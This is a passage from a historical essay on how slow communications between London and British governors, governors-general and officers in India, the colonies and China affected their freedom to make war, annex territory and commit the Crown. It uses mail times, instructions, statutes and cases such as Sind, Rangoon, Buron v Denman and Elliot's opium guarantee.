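| Bombay, 1832–33 | 221 to 308 | about 6 |
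| Calcutta, 1841 | 121 to 124 | 12 or 13 |
| Hong Kong, 1846 | 118 to 126 | 12 or 13 |
| Sydney, 1861 | 107 to 111 | 15 |
| Calcutta, 1861 | 77 to 83 | 20 |
| Bombay, 1859–60 | 57 to 67 | 25 |

For Calcutta in 1861, this gives 20 exchanges, whereas simply doubling the lag gave 26. These are still the most exchanges the mail allowed, assuming people answered at once.

The East India Company was slow to answer letters. When Lord Ellenborough, later governor-general, became president of the Board of Control in 1828, he was shocked to find London dealing with events in India more than two years old. He thought a year should be enough for a dispatch and its answer. He asked for more clerks, and for a separate letter on each subject to replace the huge general letters that London answered paragraph by paragraph. The reform was only partly successful, and in 1833 Calcutta was still sending letters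 of up to 450 numbered paragraphs. One letter, written in July 1832 to answer questions London had asked in the spring and summer of 1831, did not arrive until December 1833.

Laakso lists six replies to Bengal that the Company's London office drafted in July and August 1832. They answered ten letters, which were between 253 and 820 days old, with a median of about 590 days. If the voyage home took 128 days, a typical letter had spent some 460 days waiting for a ship in India or an answer in London. With another 128 days for the reply to go out, a five-year term held two or three exchanges, instead of the seven that sailing time alone would allow. The quickest of these replies would have allowed nearly five, and the slowest fewer than two. These estimates leave out the time each draft still needed for approval and for finding a ship.

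Faster ships alone would have done little to shorten the exchange of letters. If letters had taken 35 days each way but the 460 days of waiting had stayed the same, a typical exchange would still have taken about 530 days, and a governor would have had three or four in his term. Steam could give London much more control only if the offices also worked faster.

These were routine letters on finance, trade and law. Letters about a war got more attention, but they could still take months to answer. Glenelg answered D'Urban's defence of the Xhosa annexation 190 days after D'Urban wrote it. An average voyage home from the Cape took 72 days, which leaves about four months when the letter was either waiting for a ship or already in London.

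## What instructions said, and what the law allowed afterwards

Ministers could not answer a governor's questions quickly once he had sailed, so before he left they tried to set down in writing what he could do alone. A British governor carried a commission, which gave him his office and set out his powers in broad terms, and instructions, which told him how to use those powers. Richard Blanshard's *Commission and Instructions*, for example, allowed him to make laws for the "Public Peace welfare and good Government" of Vancouver Island with the consent of his council and assembly. The American Historical Association's two-volume *Royal instructions to British colonial governors, 1670-1776* (1935), edited by Leonard Labaree, collects the instructions from before American independence.

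George II's instructions of 18 March 1760 to Francis Bernard, the new governor of Massachusetts, have more than sixty clauses and appear in the Colonial Society of Massachusetts' *General Instructions as Governor of Massachusetts*. Bernard had to have his commission read aloud at the first meeting of his council. He also had to show the council any instructions that required its advice and consent, but he could share the rest as he found convenient. The colonists therefore knew more about his powers than about the limits on them.

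Officials copied most of these clauses from the last governor's instructions. When the Board of Trade, which advised the king on the colonies, sent him one new set, it pointed out only the changes (Documenting the American South, *To the King's most Excellent Majesty*). Officials repeated some clauses because governors ignored them. In MosaicNC's *Copy of an Instruction for the Governors of Nova Scotia, New Hampshire*, the king forbade seven governors to grant land that encroached on neighbouring Indians, and noted that "Repeated Instructions" had already gone out. In another instruction from MosaicNC, he complained that several governors had given judges secure tenure "contrary to the express Directions" they had received.

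So instructions are good evidence of what a governor had permission to do, but poor evidence of what he thought he could get away with. The penalties in them are an uncertain guide to that too. Bernard's instructions set a penalty of a year's salary for failing to send home copies of new laws, but named none in the clause that forbade him to start a war, although the king could always recall him.

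### Holding a law until London had seen it

A colonial law normally took effect as soon as the governor assented to it, and it stayed in force unless the Crown disallowed (annulled) it after reading the copy he had sent home. Bernard had to send each law within three months, or later if no ship sailed, and a duplicate by the next ship. Some colonies had avoided disallowance by passing laws that expired before London could respond. The king therefore told Bernard to refuse, with some exceptions, any law that would last less than two years. Two years is a rough measure of how long ministers thought they needed to receive, consider and answer a law.

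London wanted to decide first on riskier bills. If a bill was "of an unusual or extraordinary Nature" and touched the king's prerogative, his subjects' property or British trade, Bernard could either send a draft home and wait, or assent to a version with a suspending clause, which kept the law from operating until the king had approved it. Governors could also reserve a bill, sending it home for the Crown to give or refuse assent. Colonial Office regulations from after 1901 still required one of these procedures for most bills on currency, the armed forces or foreign treaties.

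These devices worked because a law can be delayed. A war could not be given a suspending clause, but ministers applied the same idea to smaller decisions by letting a governor take a temporary step that ministers could reverse. Bernard, for instance, could not cancel a fine of more than ten pounds without permission, but he could suspend payment while he asked.

Clause 59 extended this to unforeseen matters. If something arose that might benefit or protect the province, and his orders did not cover it, Bernard could "take Order for the present therein" with his council's consent. He then had to report quickly so that the king could ratify the action if he approved. But limiting a governor to temporary measures did little to restrain him if he occupied a harbour, as later happened at Singapore.

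The same clause prohibited war without the king's "particular Command", except against Indians in an emergency, with the council's consent. Bernard could not even license privateers against a state at peace with Britain. He therefore had the most freedom to fight the people across his land frontier, where a colony could also most easily take territory. The exception probably existed because a settlement under attack could not wait for a ship to cross the Atlantic twice, and because ministers could treat a frontier war as a local matter, whereas war with France would involve the whole British state.

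The same Colonial Office regulations still allowed governors to "take order for the present" long after the age of sail, when most of them could telegraph London. A governor could not make war on a foreign state, but he had to repel aggression at all times, and he was the first to decide what counted as aggression.

### "Repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation"

Parliament wrote a stricter rule for India in the East India Company Act of 1784. Keith (1922) reprints much of the act in *Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy*. Section 34 begins by declaring that schemes of conquest and extension of dominion in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", which gives the reason for the rule but forbids nothing. Under the narrower rule that follows, the governor-general and his council needed an express command from the Company's directors or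 their Secret Committee to declare war, begin hostilities, or make a treaty that committed them to a war or guaranteed an Indian ruler's possessions.

They could fight without that command if an Indian state had begun hostilities, or had "preparations actually made" for them, against the British in India, a ruler dependent on them, or a ruler whom the Company had a treaty obligation to defend. Even then they could fight only that state, and they had to send London their intelligence and reasons by the fastest means available.

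The word "preparations" left the governor-general the most room for judgement. A neighbour who gathered troops might be planning to invade, to fight somebody else or to defend himself, and the governor-general had to decide which. Parliament presumably added "actually" to rule out wars on suspicion, but London would have to judge his decision mostly from the evidence he chose to send. The reference to treaties also left room, since every ally the Company promised to defend gave it another possible reason for war. Parliament partly limited this by restricting new guarantees.

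Section 34 also did not stop the Company from keeping land at the end of a permitted war. Lord Cornwallis, a governor-general whom Keith describes as anxious to do what the Company wanted, defeated Tipu, the ruler of Mysore, and in 1792 he and his Indian allies made Tipu give up territory. A governor-general could fight what he regarded as a defensive war, report it properly and still enlarge British India. Several of Cornwallis's successors stretched the exceptions much further.

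Parliament could hardly have left the governor-general much less discretion. With no exceptions, he would have had to wait more than eight months for permission to fight back if attacked. If Parliament had left out only the words about preparations, he would have had to let the enemy strike first.

The governments of Madras and Bombay were under tighter control because they answered to Calcutta. They needed orders from there or from London before they fought, except in "sudden emergency or imminent danger", when it appeared dangerous to wait. Their treaties had to include, if possible, a clause that let Calcutta ratify or reject them. Calcutta could suspend them from office if they wilfully disobeyed it.

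Parliament also allowed for orders that crossed in the post. Madras and Bombay had to obey Calcutta unless they held contrary orders from London that Calcutta had not known about when it wrote. To let them check this, Calcutta had to send with its orders the dates of the last dispatches it had received from London.

Ministers could also give secret orders. If the Board of Control thought that a question of war, peace or negotiation with an Indian state required secrecy, it could send instructions to the Secret Committee of at most three Company directors, which passed them on to India without showing the other directors. A war could therefore be legal even if most of the directors, who nominally employed the governor-general, knew nothing about it. The lack of an order in the ordinary dispatches does not prove that nobody gave one.

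### What Normanby left to Hobson

In August 1839 the Marquess of Normanby, the secretary of state for war and the colonies, sent a naval captain, William Hobson, to bring New Zealand under British rule. About two thousand British subjects lived there beyond the reach of any court, and several hundred more people had recently sailed from Britain to settle. Normanby's instructions, *Marquess Normanby to Captain Hobson*, were firm on matters he had already decided. Hobson must obtain the "free and intelligent consent" of the Māori, must not buy land they needed to live on, and must never receive convicts.

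Normanby was much less definite about how much territory Britain wanted. Hobson could negotiate for "the whole or any part" of the islands that the Māori were willing to place under the queen. The legal documents were just as open-ended. In *Hobson's Instructions*, Sir George Gipps, the governor of New South Wales, wrote that the new commission extended his colony to any part of New Zealand over which the queen's sovereignty "has been, or may be, acquired", so the colony's boundary would move as Hobson gained territory.

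Ministers had long left minor matters to a governor's judgement. *George R. to Governor James Murray, Royal Instructions, 7 December 1763*, for instance, let the governor of Quebec use his "Discretion" over when and where his council should meet. Normanby left far more to Hobson's judgement, explaining that many questions would arise that nobody could foresee and admitting "my own incompetency at this distance from the scene of action". To make up for the distance, he put Hobson under Gipps in Sydney, who was close enough to get early news but too far away to be caught up in the settlers' quarrels. Because Hobson was also going out as consul, he had a separate letter from the foreign secretary, *Lord Palmerston To Captain Hobson, R.N*.

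According to an account in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, Hobson pointed out before he left that his instructions did not distinguish the North Island from the South, although the declaration of independence that Britain had recognized did not concern the South Island. He wrote on 1 August, evidently after reading a draft, and had his answer on the 15th. The same exchange might have taken ten months from New Zealand.

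In that answer, *Lord Normanby To Captain Hobson, R.N*, Normanby agreed that his remarks about Māori independence applied only to the North Island. He preferred a treaty in the South Island too, but if that proved impossible, Hobson could claim the island for the queen by right of discovery. Normanby left the choice to Hobson, with Gipps's advice, because of his own "inevitable ignorance" of the place. Hobson proclaimed British sovereignty over both islands in May 1840. A minister would normally make that decision, but Hobson's orders allowed him to make it.

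### A raid that ministers approved afterwards

An officer who exceeded his orders could face a lawsuit as well as a reprimand. Nobody could sue the Crown for a wrong, but the victim could sue the man who had committed it, and the Crown's command was generally no defence. Buron v Denman (1848) established an exception for acts against foreigners abroad, including acts that the Crown had approved only afterwards.

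In 1840 Commander Joseph Denman was patrolling the West African coast to suppress the slave trade. Perreau-Saussine (2008) describes in detail what followed. That autumn the governor of Sierra Leone asked Denman to free two British subjects, Fry Norman and her child, whom slave traders were holding at the mouth of the Gallinas river, and to use force if necessary. The captives were apparently released the day after he entered the river, but he continued the operation. Under threat of violence, the local chiefs agreed to expel the Spanish slave traders and destroy their slave pens. Denman's men burned the pens, and he took 841 freed slaves to Sierra Leone. He also gave passage to some of the traders, who were afraid of the local people. One of them, a Señor Buron, then sued him for £100,000 for the loss of his goods and slaves.

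London did not know about the raid, so it could not have stopped it. The first letter of approval that Perreau-Saussine quotes is dated 17 March 1841. There is no sign of how Denman would have treated an order to leave the slave pens alone, but the colonial secretary praised him for burning them, Palmerston recommended similar operations elsewhere, Parliament voted £4,000 to him and his men, and the Admiralty promoted him to captain.

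The government's lawyers were less enthusiastic about the raid. In 1842 Sir John Dodson, the Queen's Advocate, told the new foreign secretary, Lord Aberdeen, that he could not advise that it was "strictly justifiable". Ministers still defended Denman. According to Hansard, the attorney general told the Commons in December 1847 that he was appearing for the defence at the government's direction.

Baron Parke, the trial judge, told the jury that Denman's acts could amount to trespass, since nobody had shown that slave-owning was illegal at the Gallinas. But the government's approval, given after the landing, had turned them into an act of state, roughly an act of foreign policy, for which Buron could not sue him.

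Denman's conduct is the best clue to whether he expected that approval, since neither his orders nor the judgment shows it. As Lady Hale remarked in the UK Supreme Court's *Rahmatullah (No 2) v Ministry of Defence and another* (2017), he was clever enough to negotiate a treaty outlawing slavery before he freed most of the slaves and burned the pens. He seems to have been preparing his defence. He also knew that suppressing the slave trade was government policy, so he risked less than a governor who annexed land against his minister's known wishes.

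The defence had limits. In Johnstone v Pedlar (1921), police in Ireland had taken money from an American, and the government had formally ratified the seizure. The House of Lords still refused to apply the defence, because he was living under British protection. Lady Hale thought the foundations of the rule "very shaky". She confined the defence to a narrow class of governmental acts abroad, closely tied to foreign policy, and placed Denman's raid on the borderline.

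People who lost land or property to an annexation usually had even less chance of a remedy than Buron. When the last rajah of Tanjore died without a son, the East India Company seized his state and his private property, and his widow sued. In 1859 the Privy Council, which heard appeals from India, ruled against her, holding that ordinary courts could not judge dealings between independent states. British courts might therefore refuse to consider whether a governor had had permission to depose a ruler.

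### Keeping the gain and disowning the rest

In private law, a principal who ratifies an unauthorized act must accept the whole transaction. Suppose an agent sells his principal's horse without permission and promises the buyer that it is sound. The principal can adopt the sale or reject it, but he cannot keep the price and disown the promise. Otherwise he would take the benefit of every unauthorized bargain and leave the other party with the loss.

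The Crown faced something similar with colonial laws, since it had to approve or disallow an act as a whole. An assembly could exploit this by adding an unwelcome clause to a law the colony needed. This may be one reason the king told Bernard to insist on a separate law for each subject.

A private principal who disowned his agent's excesses but kept what the agent had bought would risk being held to the whole bargain. No comparable rule seems to have applied to conquests. Canning could disown Raffles's excesses and still hold Singapore while he made up his mind. The Dutch and the Malay chiefs who had signed could protest, but they could not take him to court.

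In Denman's case, Parke left open whether Buron could seek compensation from the Crown by a petition of right, a procedure for claims that nobody could bring as an ordinary lawsuit. If he could, approving the raid would have made the Crown liable for it in the officer's place, which is how Perreau-Saussine reads the defence. But the Victorian jurist A. V. Dicey held that no such petition was available for wrongs committed by the Crown's servants. If he was right, Buron could only ask Spain to complain on his behalf.

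Even if a petition had succeeded, the government would have had to pay only for the damage. It could still have kept a conquest, told Parliament that it regretted the war, and dismissed the man who started it.

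## British India, 1798 to 1856

In April 1844 the directors of the East India Company dismissed Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India. He had annexed Sind, a country on the lower Indus, and they objected to both the conquest and its cost. The British government then made him an earl, officially for his part in ending a war in Afghanistan, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ellenborough, Earl of*.

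A governor-general had several superiors, who often wanted different things. The directors, who had to find the money for his wars, usually wanted peace and low spending, as well as control over appointments. The president of the Board of Control, a minister, worried more about France and later about Russia, and he could bypass most of the directors by sending orders through the Secret Committee. The Cabinet had to defend in Parliament whatever the governor-general did. A governor-general who offended the directors could stay in office for years with the support of ministers, but the directors could recall him without the government's consent.

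### Wellesley's alliances, 1798 to 1805

The Marquess Wellesley reached Calcutta in May 1798. By the time he left in 1805, he had made the Company the strongest power in India, through war and through treaties called subsidiary alliances. Under these treaties, the Company stationed troops in an Indian ruler's territory and promised to defend him. In return, the ruler paid for the troops, accepted a British Resident at his court and dealt with other states only through the Company. If he fell behind with the payments, the Company could ask for land instead.

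The nizam of Hyderabad accepted a Company force in 1798 and helped the Company defeat Tipu of Mysore the following year. According to the Victorian Web, the British took districts from Mysore, and in 1800 the nizam also gave the Company land to maintain the force, including much of what he had gained from two wars with Mysore.

These alliances also helped Wellesley get round the 1784 ban on wars of conquest, with its exception for the defence of allies.

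Wellesley used this most boldly with the Marathas, a group of states in western and central India. In 1802 one Maratha ruler, Holkar, drove the peshwa, the Marathas' nominal head, out of his capital. The peshwa signed a subsidiary treaty at Bassein on 31 December, and Wellesley's younger brother Arthur, the future Duke of Wellington, led the troops who restored him. Two other Maratha rulers, Sindhia and the raja of Berar, rejected the arrangement, and in August 1803 the Company went to war with them, much as Arthur Wellesley had expected.

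London had not ordered this war. The earlier war with Mysore had the support of Henry Dundas, then president of the Board of Control, who feared that Tipu would help the French. But the directors had told Wellesley to reduce his army, and he was enlarging the Company's commitments.

London could not have prevented the Maratha war. Even if a letter took only 128 days each way, the average from Calcutta in 1820, an immediate answer to the treaty of Bassein would have arrived in mid-September 1803, about five weeks after the war began. But slow letters cannot explain why Wellesley could act this way for seven years. The directors often objected, but ministers protected him. In 1801 he forced the nawab of Oudh, in northern India, to give up more than half of his territory, and he appointed another brother, Henry, to head the commission that organized the new districts. The directors objected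 to the appointment, and the Board of Control overruled them.

Wellesley could also make ministers' approval look like the directors' approval. In one dispatch he stated that both ministers and the directors had approved the treaty of Bassein through the Secret Committee. A speaker in a debate at home replied that the directors had never discussed the treaty's merits, and that the Committee only passed on the Board's orders.

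Wellesley would probably have resisted an order to stop if it had come from the directors alone. When they told him in 1802 to close the college he had founded at Calcutta for young officials, he kept it open while he appealed to ministers. He hoped for a career in British politics, so an order from the Cabinet would have been much harder to ignore.

The Company beat Sindhia and the raja of Berar by the end of 1803, but its next war, with Holkar, began badly and was expensive. Ministers and directors then agreed to replace Wellesley with Lord Cornwallis, the former governor-general, who arrived in July 1805. Cornwallis complained that a frenzy for conquest had infected even men he had thought sensible. He planned to give up the territories and alliances west of the river Jumna but died in October, and his successor carried out only part of the plan. The Company kept Delhi, the coast of Orissa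 and the land it had taken from Oudh and Mysore.

Hansard records that in March 1806 an MP attacked Wellesley's treaties and asked for Cornwallis's letters of the previous August. He said it was time for Parliament to lay down a fixed principle for India, although it had already done so in 1784. Wellesley's enemies failed to get the Commons to condemn him, and he became foreign secretary in 1809.

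### The letters that crossed in 1838

A later governor-general, Lord Auckland, also started a war before London could answer him, but in his case ministers wanted the same war. In 1837 a Persian army besieged Herat, in western Afghanistan, and a Russian envoy arrived in Kabul. Auckland feared that Russia was gaining influence on the approaches to India. According to the article *Lord Auckland*, William Macnaghten, one of his senior officials, believed that the Afghans would welcome back Shah Shuja, a former king living in exile, while Alexander Burnes, the former British envoy at Kabul, advised against overthrowing its ruler, Dost Mohammad. Auckland followed Macnaghten's advice, and on 1 October 1838 he issued a manifesto from Simla, in the Himalayan foothills, announcing that British troops would help restore Shah Shuja.

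On 24 October Sir John Hobhouse, the president of the Board of Control, sent Auckland a dispatch favouring intervention in Afghanistan. Letters from Bombay took 64 days on average that year, so Hobhouse could not yet have seen the manifesto, and the two documents crossed on the way.

Hobhouse and Auckland had decided separately, but they had been writing to each other for months and had many of the same reports from Persia and Kabul. Still, Auckland had no order to invade when he published the manifesto, and he did not need to trick ministers into supporting it.

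A countermand could not have reached Auckland in time, because an answer to the manifesto would have taken until about February 1839 and the army assembled on the river Sutlej in late November 1838. By then the Persians had abandoned the siege of Herat, which removed one of the main reasons for the war. "Lord Auckland's Administration", a chapter in John Clark Marshman's *History of India*, records that Auckland halved the army because it no longer had to march to Herat, but sent the rest anyway.

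Auckland would probably have obeyed an order to stop. He was sometimes more cautious than his superiors in London, and once told Hobhouse that he was "always a little surprised at your warlike tone in regard to Lahore", the capital of the Sikh state in the Punjab. With a telegraph in 1838, he would probably have received permission to invade, although Hobhouse might have reconsidered if he had heard about Herat sooner.

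The army put Shah Shuja on the throne in 1839, and Auckland became an earl. According to an exchange in Hansard from 1879, Hobhouse sent a dispatch in July 1839 that warned against occupying Afghanistan permanently. But the troops stayed, and in November 1841 Kabul rose against them. Afghans destroyed the retreating garrison in January 1842, and the British left the country later that year without gaining any territory. Huttenback (1962), in *British Relations with Sind 1799-1843*, writes that Hobhouse and Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, had recommended the policy, that the Board and the Company had asked Auckland to serve a second term, and that Auckland had already resigned when the revolt began. Huttenback is correcting a common belief that Auckland had defied London and lost his post for it.

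The directors as a body had little say in any of this. Hobhouse later told a parliamentary committee that he had made the war himself, without their knowledge.

### Napier in Sind

During the Afghan war the British forced the amirs of Sind, the family of chiefs who ruled the country, to accept British troops and treaties that reduced their independence. Ellenborough replaced Auckland in February 1842 and announced that British India wanted no more territory. The Secret Committee warmly approved. But in September he decided to demand new treaties from the amirs because British officers had intercepted letters in which some of them seemed to be plotting against the British. The amirs would give up land, and in return the Company would stop collecting tribute.

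Ellenborough left it to Sir Charles Napier, the new commander in Sind, to decide whether the letters were genuine. "You are much more competent to decide on the spot," he wrote. The Duke of Wellington told Ellenborough that the Cabinet disliked his giving Napier so much freedom. Napier was sixty, had spent decades in minor posts, and knew nothing about India. In November Ellenborough also closed the office of the political agents in Sind, who dealt with the amirs and had been his main source of information apart from Napier.

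Ellenborough then punished the wrong amir. He suspected Nasir Khan of Hyderabad, in the south (not the nizam's city), of treason, but took land from another amir of the same name, at Khairpur in the north. Major James Outram, a former political agent, told Napier that there must be an error. Huttenback found no evidence that Napier told Ellenborough. Napier's instructions also allowed him to correct the error himself.

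Napier took the side of Ali Murad, a northern amir who wanted to replace his elderly brother Rustam as chief. In December 1842 Rustam gave up the title, then said that his brother had forced him to. Napier refused to restore him. In January Napier marched into the desert and blew up Imamgarh, an amir's fort with no garrison, although Britain was not at war with Sind.

Outram returned to negotiate, and on 12 February all but one of the amirs signed the new treaty. He repeatedly asked Napier to halt, because the army's advance was alarming the amirs and their Baluchi followers. Napier answered on the 15th that he would make no peace. Baluchi troops attacked Outram's residence at Hyderabad, and on 17 February Napier defeated the amirs' army at Miani. The British had 63 men killed, and estimates of the Baluchi dead ranged from two thousand to six thousand.

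Napier had permission to do much of this. Ellenborough had authorized him to use force and even listed the lands that Nasir Khan of Hyderabad would lose if Napier had to move troops towards the city. But nobody had ordered Napier to conquer the whole country. Ellenborough himself had departed from the policy he had announced and London had approved.

London had a slim chance of stopping the war. Ellenborough decided on the new treaties on 11 September 1842, 159 days before the battle of Miani. At the pace of the 1841 mails, an immediate answer could have reached him in mid-January, but official mail was seldom that fast. The London Gazette records that a letter Napier wrote to Ellenborough on 17 April 1843 reached East India House on 2 August, 107 days later. Huttenback states that a letter telling Ellenborough to avoid hostilities arrived three months after the battle. Elsewhere he dates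 a warning from Lord Ripon, the Board's president, to 3 June, also after the battle.

Ellenborough, by contrast, had plenty of time to restrain Napier. A letter and its reply usually took about three weeks, and the draft treaties reached Napier 97 days before the battle. Ellenborough used that time to encourage him, approving an ultimatum to Rustam and the support for Ali Murad. He was too far away to intervene only in the last few days, after the amirs had signed.

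It is harder to say whether Napier would have obeyed. He wrote that he hoped to act on his own responsibility, "going right before there is time to set me wrong", which is unusually direct evidence that a man on the spot meant to exploit slow letters. He also told Ellenborough in February that he would act as circumstances required unless he received further instructions, but this did not constrain him because none could arrive in time. A firm order in November, before he had committed himself, might still have held him back.

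Napier also controlled what his superiors learned. Outram gave him notes of his meetings with the amirs, who had denied the charges and asked for Rustam's return as chief. Napier promised to forward the notes to Ellenborough but didn't. A copy reached London through the governor of Bombay, and Ellenborough first heard of the notes when the Secret Committee asked why he had not sent them. In his dispatch after Miani, Napier wrote that the amirs had signed the treaty on 14 February, although he had letters from Outram giving the date as the 12th. The later date made his advance look more reasonable.

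Huttenback attributes the annexation of Sind to the personalities of Ellenborough and Napier in an age of slow communications. The article *British Annexation of Sind in 1843* (1997) contrasts such explanations with those that stress the search for a defensible frontier, and proposes an economic one. The economic argument has some merit, since Ellenborough wanted free trade along the Indus, asked the directors for six steamers, and planned a great trading city on the river. Napier's ambition helps explain why the war began in February 1843, but he did not create Ellenborough's interest in the Indus.

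### Why Britain kept Sind

According to Huttenback, William Gladstone later recalled that the whole Cabinet had opposed the annexation. Ellenborough defended it in a letter to Queen Victoria, which the notes to *Inadvertent Expansion* date to 27 June 1843. He argued that a balance of power kept the peace in Europe, but that in India the British had overthrown every rival, and "to exist we must continue to be supreme". This argument could have justified almost any conquest in India.

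Peel, the prime minister, was less convinced. He privately called the treatment of the amirs disgraceful, and he told Ellenborough that a governor-general could not expect ministers to ratify whatever he did. But he also wrote that time, distance and events "may have so fettered our discretion" that Britain had to keep Sind. When Lord Ashley, a member of Peel's party, asked the Commons in February 1844 to restore the amirs, Peel opposed him, partly because restoring or compensating them would strain Sind's revenues. Ashley lost by a large majority.

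Ripon had asked Ellenborough to treat the amirs more generously and to judge each one's guilt separately. Although Ellenborough had complained that London sent him too few instructions, he refused, arguing that the amirs' return would weaken the British position on the Indus.

The directors were less forgiving than ministers. In November 1843 a group of the Company's shareholders proposed a resolution calling the conquest "un-called for, impolitic and unjust". They withdrew it under government pressure, but in April 1844 the directors recalled Ellenborough. Their official reasons were insubordination and his long absences from Bengal. Huttenback thinks the real reasons were Sind and its cost. Weapons and Warfare's *Maharaja Ranjit Singh* adds that the directors feared he would attack the Punjab next, and that the queen told Peel the recall was unwise.

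The Commons voted thanks to Napier and his army on 12 February. Hansard prints Ellenborough's acknowledgement, which he wrote at Calcutta on 29 April and the Speaker announced on 7 June. By then the directors had dismissed Ellenborough.

Napier governed Sind until 1847. The amirs went into exile, and most of the survivors or their descendants could not return until 1855. In 1850 a British commission found that Ali Murad had used a forged version of Rustam's abdication to claim extra land. Britain annexed Ali Murad's territory too, gaining again from the intrigue that Napier had supported.

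### A combustible commodore at Rangoon

The war in Burma began with a small claim for damages. Two British merchant captains complained that the governor of Rangoon, a Burmese port, had fined and imprisoned them. According to Cobden's pamphlet on the war, reprinted by Econlib, they asked for £1,920 and officials in India cut the claim to £920. Everyone in the disputes before the governor was a British subject, so he had not favoured Burmese merchants over foreigners.

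In late 1851 the governor-general, Lord Dalhousie, asked Commodore George Lambert to go to Rangoon and obtain redress. Lambert, who had two warships on the river below Calcutta, was a Royal Navy officer and reported to the Admiralty. Dalhousie could ask for his help but had little power to discipline him, and faster letters from London could not have changed that.

At Rangoon Lambert heard more complaints. According to the naval history site pdavis.nl, he sent to India for further instructions and demanded the governor's dismissal. On 1 January 1852 a friendly message arrived from the king, who promised to replace the governor. But Burmese officials then insulted a party of officers whom Lambert had sent ashore with a letter. Within days Lambert blockaded the port and seized a ship belonging to the king, and fighting followed. The ship was still with the British squadron three months later,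 according to a list of vessels that a naval officer sent to Calcutta and The London Gazette published.

Dalhousie had wanted compensation and had not ordered Lambert to take the ship. In a private letter he called Lambert the "combustible commodore". But Dalhousie did not return the ship and apologize. On 15 March he sent the king an ultimatum, and on 14 April British troops stormed Rangoon.

Lambert could have consulted Calcutta again, since a steamer could cross the Bay of Bengal and return within a couple of weeks, but he chose not to wait. He had just asked Calcutta for instructions, which suggests that he might have obeyed a clear order to leave the ship alone if Dalhousie had thought to send one. London was too far away to help, since a reply took about four months and Rangoon fell little more than three months after the seizure.

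Ministers in London had ample time to refuse the annexation. Dalhousie proclaimed it on 20 December 1852, after London had had time for at least two exchanges of letters since Lambert took the ship, and ministers had approved it before he announced it. A soldier named William Appleby copied the proclamation into a letter home, which is on The Anglo-Burmese Library's *William Appleby* page. Weapons and Warfare adds that Dalhousie threatened to take the whole kingdom if the king objected, and that Britain took Pegu, the province that included Rangoon, without a treaty. *Inadvertent Expansion* uses Lower Burma as an example of how slow letters weakened the capital's control, which is true of the war but not of the annexation.

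Lambert does not seem to have suffered for his part in it. In May 1852 he was still at Rangoon, sending boats up the Irrawaddy, and in August the Admiralty published his report in The London Gazette.

### Prize money, honours and debt

Soldiers could profit from a war even if the Company lost money on it. When an army captured an enemy's treasure, the Crown usually let the troops divide it by rank as prize money. Even a favourable treaty brought them no prize money. When a fellow officer congratulated Napier on his Indian appointment, he replied, "All I want is to catch the rupees for my girls." According to the Victorian Web, he had no money of his own and three daughters to provide for. He received £70,000 after Hyderabad surrendered its treasure.

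Napier's diary, in which he compared himself with Alexander the Great, suggests that he wanted glory even more than prize money, so his share does not prove that he marched on Hyderabad to get it. But the decision to accept or reject the amirs' submission was his, and he stood to lose a fortune if he accepted. Outram, who had argued for peace, gave his own share to charity.

Governors-general cared more about titles than money. Wellesley refused £100,000 from the treasure taken at Tipu's capital, but he was furious when the king made him an Irish marquess rather than an English one, and called the title a "double-gilt potato". The Crown granted such honours on the advice of ministers, so a governor-general who wanted one had good reason to put the ministers' wishes before those of the directors. Honours could also arrive before the full consequences of a war were known, as when Auckland received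 his earldom about two years before the disaster at Kabul. A governor-general who kept the peace and saved money could expect the directors' gratitude but was unlikely to receive a vote of thanks from Parliament.

Indian taxpayers bore most of the cost of these wars, through the revenues of India. The directors complained first and loudest because they had to borrow when those revenues fell short. Ministers could keep a conquest without asking British taxpayers for much, so their objections to its expense were weaker than they sounded. Napier claimed that Sind produced £360,000 a year and left a surplus of £300,000 after paying for its civil government. Joseph Hume, a radical MP who had also signed the shareholders' resolution, said the province actually lost nearly £1 million a year because it needed a garrison of 13,000 or 14,000 men. Huttenback thinks Hume was closer to the truth.

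Debt could also encourage expansion, because new land promised new revenue. This was part of the appeal of Oudh, which was already a subsidiary ally when Wellesley took half of it. In 1855 Dalhousie proposed to take over the government of the rest but leave the king his title. The directors and the Board authorized him to annex the kingdom outright, and he did so in February 1856.

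## The China coast, 1839 to 1857

Captain Charles Elliot committed Britain to pay for more than 20,000 chests of opium, though he had no army or revenue. He was a naval officer and the chief superintendent of British trade in China, with little power over the merchants there. The Chinese government confined European trade to the port of Canton, where British merchants sold Indian opium in defiance of Chinese law. In a memorial to Lord Palmerston, the foreign secretary, the merchants estimated that opium imports had grown from 4,100 chests in 1796 to more than 30,000 in 1837.

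In March 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, came to Canton to end the opium trade. On the 18th he ordered the foreigners to hand over their opium. When Elliot, the British superintendent of trade, reached the merchants' quarter on the 24th, Lin withdrew their Chinese servants, cut off their food supplies and let nobody leave. Lin had noticed how weak Elliot's position was, and wrote, "I would ask what it is then that Elliot superintends?" British ships full of opium had lain off the coast for years, and Elliot had never made them leave.

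### Two million pounds' worth of opium

On 27 March Elliot ordered British subjects, in the queen's name, to surrender their opium to him by six o'clock that evening. He made the government liable to every owner who complied, and warned that it would owe nothing to those who missed the deadline. The next day he pledged Lin 20,283 chests, about two-thirds of a year's imports, which the merchants valued at between two and three million pounds. Most of the opium belonged to people in India and elsewhere, so a merchant who gave it up on his own would have had to answer to its owners. In their memorial, the merchants praised Elliot's public spirit and asked Palmerston to honour the guarantee as soon as possible.

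Elliot had no authority to give one. In June 1838 Palmerston had written to him that the government would not help British subjects to break Chinese law, and that smugglers must bear any losses from stricter enforcement themselves. But Palmerston had not foreseen that a Chinese official would detain the whole foreign community, including the British superintendent. Elliot issued his order nine days after Lin's demand, and his letters that year took at least sixteen weeks to reach London, so he could not have received instructions in time. Another letter like the one of 1838 would probably not have stopped him, since he thought lives were at stake.

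Elliot took the opium himself before Lin received it because merchants who surrendered contraband directly to Lin would have had only a weak private grievance. In a notice to British subjects that spring, he said he had wanted to place the right to demand full indemnity "directly in the Queen". He admitted that this had left the Crown with "immense public liabilities". On 13 April, while still confined, he also offered the governor of Macao, a nearby Portuguese settlement, as much British Treasury money as its defence required. The governor thanked him but stayed neutral.

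Lin destroyed the opium in June, so London could not return it as Glenelg had returned land that a governor had taken at the Cape. Ministers could pay the owners, make China pay them, or tell the merchants that the government would not honour a promise made in the queen's name.

### The Cabinet's own reasons

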